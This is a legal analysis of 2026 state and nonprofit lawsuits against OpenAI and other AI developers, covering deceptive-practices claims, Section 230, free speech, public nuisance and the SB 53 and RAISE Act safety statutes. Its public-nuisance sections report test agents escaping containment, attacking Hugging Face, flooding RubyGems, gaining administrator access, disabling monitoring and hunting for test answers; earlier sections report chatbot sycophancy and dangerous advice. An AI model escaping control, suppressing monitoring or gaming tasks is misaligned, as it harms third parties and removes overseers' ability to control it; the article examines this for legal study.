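Attorneys general had also brought similar claims against social media companies earlier. Many of the October claims repeat those that Meta had settled in August. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the state's deceptive-practices law within a few days in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

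### The Federal Trade Commission's part

The FTC enforces the law on which these were modeled but has used it less against chatbot makers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm, enforce age limits, inform parents and make money from engagement. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, so the companies had to answer but were not accused of anything.

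A civil investigative demand is more serious, since the FTC uses it to look for violations. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on one unnamed source, that on 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic such demands about safety incidents.

The states can also ask for more money than the FTC. A state can seek civil penalties in its first complaint. The FTC generally cannot seek them for a company's first deceptive claim unless the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule, such as the children's privacy rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's quickest way of getting refunds.

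### Florida's complaint

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June. Four of the ten counts in the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) rely on the state's deceptive-practices law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two product-liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida names Altman because it alleges that he personally chose which features to release and directed safety policy. The Innovation Attorney notes that Florida's law can apply to officers who directed a deceptive practice or knowingly allowed it.

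The challenged statements vary widely in specificity. OpenAI says on its website that safety is "core to our mission". In LinkedIn advertisements, it told parents that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026). Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and other posts presented it as a way to manage one's health. Florida complains that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

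Florida cites two studies to show that these claims were false. In an international study, about 45% of chatbots' answers on news had significant problems. In the other study, people who used AI to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people without it. Two users in that study described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from months to about a week to launch the model a day before a Google event.

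The worst allegations are about deaths. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan it. Sam Nelson, a student from Texas, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him two drugs were safe to combine. Florida also says the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 had asked ChatGPT about his gun and about when the student union was busiest. The Florida Attorney General's Office opened a criminal investigation before it sued.

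The GPT-4o allegation bears directly on what OpenAI said about its testing. But several of the studies covered chatbots in general, and some of the most disturbing lines in the complaint come from research on companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or partner. A judge would want to know how often ChatGPT itself behaved that way, and in which version.

The children's-data count relies on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA requires a company to notify a parent and get consent when it collects personal information from a child under 13, but unless the service is directed to children, the company must have "actual knowledge" that it is doing so. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check, that the paid version did not verify the age a user gave, and that tens of thousands of users in Florida are under 13. It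 infers OpenAI's knowledge largely from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT. A court may well want something closer to proof that OpenAI knew particular accounts belonged to children under 13.

States can enforce COPPA themselves, but only in federal court. Florida therefore said that it was not enforcing COPPA, and that a breach of COPPA is an unfair practice under Florida law. OpenAI moved the case to the federal court in Fort Pierce. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Cannon was to oversee it. In September, about two months later, the court sent the case back to state court without ruling on the substance. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the court held it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law.

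### The eight states and Texas

The October suits share much of their text, and all of the states that sued except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article credited to the newsletter Platformer, points out that only eight states sued, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

The eight states challenge much the same claims of safety and reliability as Florida does, but they also cite conduct that they say made OpenAI falsely appear cautious. Bernard and Hendrix list OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, its unkept pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. It is a stretch to treat a corporate structure as a misleading statement, since few people choose a chatbot by its developer's legal form. The age ratings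 are much better evidence because parents use them to decide what a child may install.

The states allege harms including violence, suicide, bad medical and tax advice, delusions and weaker critical thinking. They blame many of these on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land. The states say the company wanted ChatGPT to be agreeable because that kept people talking to it. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law. Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents.

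The eight states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models until it shows that they are aligned with human values.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and in August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter limits. It also said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The new features may help OpenAI oppose an order governing its future conduct, but they do little to defend the claims it made before introducing them. The states could also cite them as a sign that the earlier protections fell short.

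Texas filed on 23 October in Collin County, again naming Altman. It brings only two counts, one under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety. The complaint repeats much of Florida's wording, including the allegation that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". The two states share a law firm, Keller Postman. Texas cites many of the same deaths and adds the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over which that province has sued OpenAI.

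Texas alleges that OpenAI violates the SCOPE Act by failing to verify who a child's parent is and failing to give verified parents the tools the law requires, such as a way to limit the sale of the child's data. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per deceptive practice and OpenAI's gains from the conduct. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas.

When Paxton sued OpenAI, he was the Republican nominee for the US Senate, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund the campaign. Klibanoff (2026) also reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action over Musk's chatbot Grok, which people had used to make fake pornographic images, including of children. These facts are a reason to be careful about reading the choice of defendant as a judgement on which chatbot is most dangerous, though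 they are not a defence to a deception claim.

### How many violations

Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. Suppose a judge finds that OpenAI made 20 misleading statements and that they reached one million people in Florida. These numbers and the 20,000 for children are invented for illustration, although Florida does allege that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state.

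| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement | 20 | $200,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each exposed user | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

OpenAI could pay the first amount without noticing. The last is 50,000 times larger, for the same conduct.

Courts have often counted violations by the number of people a deceptive claim reached. In 1973 the California Supreme Court, in a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, counted one violation for each person who heard the false pitch, regardless of how many falsehoods it contained. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that each of nearly 18 million Reader's Digest mailings that broke an FTC order was a separate violation. But the penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. Judges set the amount within the maximum, considering the seriousness of the conduct and the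 company's ability to pay. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

The state must also prove the number of violations. California won about $344 million from Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. In 2022 an appeals court cut the award to $302 million because the state had not shown what the company's sales staff said in some of their conversations. Florida would face a similar problem. A person who uses ChatGPT has not necessarily seen an advertisement on LinkedIn, so counting every user as a violation would probably give too high a number for most of the statements. Counting users makes more sense for a claim on the sign-up page, or for an omission, since OpenAI would have failed to warn every user.

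None of these rulings binds a Florida judge on Florida's statute, but they suggest that a court is unlikely to impose a multi-billion-dollar penalty or to count violations by statement. OpenAI still cannot rule out a very large penalty, which probably gives the states some leverage in settlement talks.

### Sales talk and warnings

The law allows puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. OpenAI has a good argument that "core to our mission" is puffery, and the line about experts in a pocket probably is too. The claim about always-on protections for teenagers, however, describes a feature, and anyone can test whether it exists and is always on. The states would do better to rely on a few claims like that than on many about OpenAI's values.

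They argue that even the vaguer claims can amount to promises in context. For example, a parent who reads about OpenAI's commitment to safety next to a description of parental controls may reasonably take the two together.

OpenAI can also point to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had invented a lawsuit. The court found, partly because of the warnings, that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. That reasoning could weaken the claims about reliability. But in deception law a warning has to be prominent enough to correct the impression an advertisement gives, and Florida says OpenAI's advertisements had no warnings. Advice to check important facts also does not alert parents to the risk that a chatbot might encourage a child to harm himself.

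### Who caused the harm

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death on misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms that required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards.

This could matter for the negligence and product-liability counts, in which Florida must connect ChatGPT's behaviour to an injury. The deaths could easily be attributed to the shooter instead. Florida replies that OpenAI could foresee such uses and designed a product that went along with them.

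The defence is much less useful against the deception counts, which a state can win even if it loses the argument about who caused a shooting. A misleading claim is unlawful because of what consumers are likely to believe, whether or not anybody dies. Here the deaths serve mainly as evidence that the safety claims were false and that OpenAI knew or should have known it. OpenAI might reply that Florida's test requires detriment to the consumer, and that people who used a free service lost nothing. Florida has anticipated this by arguing that users give up their data in exchange for the service.

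### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue whoever wrote it, but usually not Facebook.

Another advantage of suing over safety claims is that the defence does not seem to cover OpenAI's own advertising, because OpenAI wrote it. The defence could matter more for the counts about what ChatGPT told people.

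OpenAI could argue that Section 230 protects it because ChatGPT assembles answers from other people's text in response to users' prompts, much as a search engine builds a snippet from a web page. But the law does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and when ChatGPT composes new advice, it is hard to name another author. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. The search-engine comparison is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately, but most of the states' examples involve text that the chatbot composed.

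### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The leading ruling on this defence came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output, partly because users have a right to receive speech. It did not rely on Section 230.

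On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. She reasoned that the company had explained how its product resembled video games and other protected media, but not why words strung together by a language model are expression. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment protects decisions that people have handed over to AI. Conway also allowed the product-liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

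Both sides sometimes overstate the ruling. Judge Conway did not hold that AI output is unprotected, and she could have revisited the question with more evidence, but Garcia and other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026 before she did. The ruling is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other judges.

OpenAI is now making a similar argument in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026 that the widow of one victim had asked a federal court to reject the free speech defense. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because people use ChatGPT to learn about politics and medicine, and a state that could punish any answer it disliked would have great power over what they read. OpenAI also makes deliberate choices about how the model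 should respond. But the more OpenAI presents the output as its own expression, the harder it becomes to claim under Section 230 that somebody else provided it. A defendant may argue both in the alternative, though a judge will probably notice the tension between them.

The deception counts mostly avoid the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so a court could rule on OpenAI's claims about teenagers without answering that question. Florida gives up some of this advantage when it calls ChatGPT's use of "I" a deceptive representation, because that argument treats the chatbot's output itself as advertising.

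### What a court could order

The natural remedy for a misleading claim is an order to stop making it, perhaps with a correction. OpenAI could comply with such an order by changing its advertising and leaving ChatGPT as it is. This limits deceptive-practices law as a way of making AI safer, because a company can reduce its liability under that law by promising less.

This may be why the states ask for much more. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Texas wants a court-approved evaluator to review every new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans.

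Florida can tie its request to counts of negligence and defective design, but Texas has only its two statutes, neither of which sets a standard for when a model is safe enough to release. Texas's allegations would support age checks, parental consent and clear warnings much more directly than the evaluator. To order the evaluator, a judge would have to find that no honest description of ChatGPT could cure the deception, and then choose a safety standard that the Texas legislature had not written.

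## Public nuisance and dangerous testing

Public nuisance law can also cover work that a company does in private because, unlike deceptive-practices law, it does not depend on what the company says. California Attorney General Rob Bonta used it in *People v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. California alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it was still developing, and that this endangered anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

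### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running experimental models as agents in a test environment that should have kept them off the public internet. Hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share. By California's count, about 1,200 agents used a message board during the episode, and roughly 700 later took part in the attack (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI said in August that the agents had been looking for answers to their test tasks.

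OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The state says that earlier, in May and June, agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. In another incident, it says, agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

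The most quoted allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the incidents it has identified were of low severity and had little or no impact. Both statements can be true, because an incident count doesn't measure harm. The dates of the incidents matter more than the total, because incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would make the attack on Hugging Face look foreseeable, while those it discovered afterwards would mainly support an order about future testing.

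### The claims and the money

California sued under two laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a court can treat a breach of almost any other law as "unlawful" under it. The state's main theory under this law resembles the deception claims in Florida and Texas. OpenAI had assured people that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, and California says those assurances were misleading because the company did not follow its own internal policies.

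The state wants $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 losses of control, the total would be $200,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the total would be $44 million. OpenAI could afford either amount. Counting every Californian who received a misleading assurance could produce a far larger figure, as in Florida's case.

California also wants OpenAI to give up the profits it made from the alleged practices. Testing doesn't make money by itself, so the state would have to link the profits to models that OpenAI trained this way. A judge would then have to estimate how much of those profits came from inadequate safeguards, which would be difficult. An order governing future tests is probably the more important part of the case.

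The second claim is public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as, among other things, anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant caused it. The state can sue even if it has suffered no loss itself.

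### Lead paint and opioids

California's leading precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued paint companies over lead paint in old houses. A trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. The Court of Appeal upheld most of the ruling but limited it to houses built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger to children; making and selling it would not have been enough.

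Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in 2021, when it reversed a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million towards the state's opioid crisis. It reasoned that a manufacturer loses control of its product once it is sold, and that holding the manufacturer responsible anyway could make it liable for the product's use forever. It also thought the trial judge had taken over a policy problem that belonged to the legislature.

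The San Francisco trial court is bound by *ConAgra* but not by the Oklahoma decision. Other recent rulings are also divided. Morgan Lewis' *plastics recycling fraud and the continued expansion of public nuisance claims* (2025), a law firm's commentary, contrasts a California court that accepted a nuisance claim about plastics with a New York court that rejected one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed some nuisance claims by school districts against social media companies and dismissed others.

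### Which right belongs to the public

Traditional public nuisances include blocking a road and polluting a river. *Abuse of Public Nuisance Tort Litigation Is the Real Nuisance*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article, gives the example of a factory that dumps toxic waste in a river, and objects to extending the law to companies that make or sell legal products. OpenAI's testing is closer to the factory's dumping than selling lead paint was, because OpenAI was carrying out a dangerous activity on its own systems, not selling something to Hugging Face, and the danger spread.

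But the agents attacked a private company's servers. If somebody breaks into a shop, the owner has a claim, and the public usually has no separate one. The Oklahoma court similarly held that many individual injuries do not by themselves amount to the violation of a public right.

California therefore argues that the danger is shared, because any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) lists the state's examples, including power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. *ConAgra* supports this argument. Each house in that case was private property, but the Court of Appeal treated housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity. A judge could reasonably treat the internet the same way.

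RubyGems may be a better example for California than Hugging Face, because RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May, which shut out every new user at once. If the state can prove that OpenAI's agents caused the suspension, it will have evidence of one event that affected a considerable number of people.

The fear that an agent could shut down a power grid or hospital is probably the weakest part of California's case, because the state has not described an agent doing so. Courts can act before a disaster, and in the nineteenth century some American courts treated gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance although it had never exploded. But they still needed a good reason to expect serious harm, and 80 mostly minor incidents would not establish that a hospital is likely to fail.

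### How unreasonable the testing was

A judge will weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of OpenAI's conduct. California complains that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. On its own, this practice does not count heavily against the company, because a developer has to test a model without the training that makes it refuse in order to learn whether it can hack, and the public benefits if the developer finds out before release.

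The more serious charge is that OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it could not secure or properly monitor. Under *ConAgra*, California must show that the company knew of the hazard. The state notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But OpenAI could have known that such attacks were possible without knowing that this particular test environment was likely to fail. Evidence that employees noticed problems in the weeks before the July attack and kept the tests running anyway would be much stronger.

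OpenAI has publicly responded that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported attacks by their models. Common practice can help a defendant show that it behaved reasonably, but it is not conclusive. In a 1932 negligence case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most tugs did not carry them, because it reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

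The answer could even hurt OpenAI. If no developer can reliably contain such models, a judge may conclude that the tests need stricter conditions instead of finding them acceptable. But OpenAI has a fair point about the remedy, since an order against one company would leave its competitors free to run the same tests.

The company might also argue that California already regulates severe AI risks through its frontier safety statute. Under the Civil Code, nothing done under the "express authority" of a statute can be a nuisance. That defence looks weak, because a law requiring developers to publish safety plans does not expressly authorise them to run tests that escape containment.

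### Causation when an agent acts alone

Causation was difficult to prove in the older cases. The paint companies objected that nobody could trace the paint in a given house to their advertisements from decades earlier. Johnson & Johnson had sold only about 3% of the prescription opioids in Oklahoma, and doctors and patients made their own decisions about the drugs. In New York, the court blamed plastic pollution on the people who threw away the packaging.

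OpenAI has no comparable third party to blame. It trained the models, chose the tests and ran the agents. A California law in force since January 2026 also largely prevents it from arguing that the agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm." OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

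The law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that the law does not apply when the plaintiff is the state and the victim is someone else. Even if a judge agreed, California would have a strong argument under ordinary causation rules. A company that releases something dangerous is usually responsible for foreseeable damage, whether or not it chose the victim.

Florida's nuisance count is harder to argue than California's. The Florida Attorney General asks the court to abate a nuisance that consists largely of ChatGPT's responses to users. OpenAI can point to the decisions those users made afterwards and use Oklahoma's reasoning about products. California avoids most of that argument because its claim focuses on testing.

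### What abatement could mean for a training programme

Abatement requires the defendant to end or repair the nuisance. With lead paint, workers could inspect a house and remove the hazard. A training programme has no comparably clear point at which the hazard is gone, so the court would have to decide what counts as safe testing.

The simplest order would forbid OpenAI from testing models with strong hacking abilities unless an independent expert had approved the test environment. The judge could also require continuous monitoring and quick reports to the state when an agent escapes. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments, so the judge could also order the company to pay into a fund, like the one in *ConAgra*, for inspecting and repairing the systems its agents entered.

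An order also has to be clear enough to obey. "Test safely" would be too vague, and a judge has little expertise in choosing a technical standard. The court could instead hold OpenAI to its own policies, which California says it broke. It could also draw on commitments from October 2025, when Bonta reviewed the company's plan to restructure. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the state had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". That phrase is also too general for an injunction, but any specific promises behind it could be useful. An order based on the company's own commitments would be easier to defend on appeal than one based on a standard the judge had invented, although OpenAI could respond by writing weaker policies.

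OpenAI may argue that there is nothing left to abate. After Florida asked in September for an order against unsupervised development, the company said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). It has also published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. Courts tend to be wary of this argument when the defendant can restart at any time. California can also cite OpenAI's disclosure in early October, which Boone describes, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had fixed the problem after July.

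### Subpoenas and the charge of stonewalling

Much of the case depends on what OpenAI knew, and the company holds most of the evidence. An attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to demand documents, written answers and testimony before filing a suit. In California, the subject must be within the office's authority and the demand must be reasonably specific and relevant, but the state does not have to show that the company probably broke the law. The company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and object that a request is too broad. If the two sides cannot agree, the state has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

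Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California says that OpenAI replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

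The accusation is hard to judge from outside. Bonta sued about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and a large company can take longer than that to collect and review its records. Some redactions may be justified, since a detailed account of a security failure could help another attacker. But if California's description is accurate, OpenAI's refusal to list the known incidents is more troubling than the redactions, because such a list should not take months to prepare, particularly when OpenAI had already given the state a total.

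Now that California has sued, both sides can demand evidence under the court's ordinary rules, and the state can question OpenAI's employees under oath. OpenAI can use the same rules to question the state, which it could not do during the investigation. In California's courts, this process can generally begin before the judge decides whether the complaint is legally sufficient.

Other states are also investigating. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and Montana leads a multistate inquiry. An attorney general may have trouble enforcing a demand against a company based in another state, because the court must first have jurisdiction over the company. Bonta does not have that problem with OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco. Cooperation between states can also save work, since a company that has already collected its records for one office has less reason to call another request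 too burdensome.

The Constitution also limits subpoenas. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking a Texas demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. An AI company could make a similar claim if an attorney general targeted it for its public views. OpenAI would struggle to make that claim here because the investigation followed an attack that the company had disclosed.

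### Iowa's count on testing agents

Iowa challenged the testing of autonomous agents in a separate count of its October suit, a month before California sued. Most of Iowa's suit is about ChatGPT's effect on users. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, quotes Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird as saying that a technology company cannot make money by hurting the state's children and "use them as lab rats". Campbell (2026), in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, notes that the eight states' suits also deal with OpenAI's rogue agents.

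The two kinds of experiment raise different legal problems. A teenager who uses ChatGPT is a consumer, so a claim that the product is unsafe fits fairly easily into a consumer-protection suit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, which OpenAI did not advertise or sell. Where Iowa relies on its consumer-fraud act, it will have to connect the testing to a sale, an advertisement or some other dealing with consumers. It could argue that OpenAI misled customers about how carefully it tests its models, but that claim would again depend on what the company said.

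If Iowa's courts accept a broader theory, other states could also use their consumer statutes against internal testing. California's nuisance claim seems to fit such testing better, because it allows the state to object to the test itself without having to find a customer affected by it.

### The nonprofits' attempt to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They are not asking for money but want an order barring the companies from developing more advanced models.

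The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's November statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. They then point to thousands of reported loss-of-control events and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

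These statements make it difficult for the companies to call the risk imaginary, but they do not show when harm will occur or which company will cause it. An executive's estimate of the odds is also weaker evidence for a court order than a record of what happened in a test. The nonprofits can cite past incidents, but most of those would support stricter controls on testing more directly than an end to development.

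Before a court reaches those questions, the nonprofits must show that they have standing, meaning that they are entitled to sue. Until 2004, almost anybody could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then changed the law, and a private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. A general fear of catastrophe, even a reasonable one, does not meet that requirement.

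An organisation can sometimes get around this by showing that it had to spend its own resources. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer after its staff spent time helping members deal with the insurer's policy. The nonprofits could try to show that they diverted staff from other work to respond to AI incidents. Pointing to their regular campaigning would be less convincing, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count.

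Public nuisance law also restricts who can sue. A private person can sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to them, meaning that their injury differs from everyone else's. The rule prevents thousands of people from bringing separate suits over one blocked road. It is especially difficult for the nonprofits, because the more widespread they say the danger is, the harder it is to show that their own injury is different. They have sued only under the Unfair Competition Law, using nuisance as the unlawful practice, possibly to avoid this restriction. The companies will probably argue that the requirement should still apply when the claim is relabelled.

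Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that also represents the November plaintiffs, faces a similar difficulty in its own earlier suit. On 29 September it accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law by attacking Hugging Face. Under that law, the owner or lessee of the affected computer can sue if they suffer a loss, so Hugging Face would be a much more obvious plaintiff.

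California does not have to meet any of these tests, because state law authorises the attorney general to sue on the public's behalf over unfair competition and public nuisances. But even an attorney general would find it hard to win the order the nonprofits want. California's judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy, and whether five of the world's largest AI developers should stop building better models is an extreme example.

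## Statutes that bind developers to their own safety plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its plan, so the judge doesn't have to come up with a safety standard, as a judge ordering safer model testing under nuisance law would. By early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not publicly brought such a suit, although a watchdog group had twice accused OpenAI of violations.

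### What California requires

Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply only to companies that exceed both the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that, by outside estimates, only a few models then exceeded the computing threshold.

The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

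A company's safety framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any other steps it took to follow the framework. Developers usually put this summary in a "system card", the technical report that accompanies a release.

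A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which is reportable without any injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

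SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. They can report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

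Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, then negotiated a compromise that kept some of the original. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

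| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No |
| Enforcement | Attorney general sues | Department of Financial Services has broad powers |
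| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

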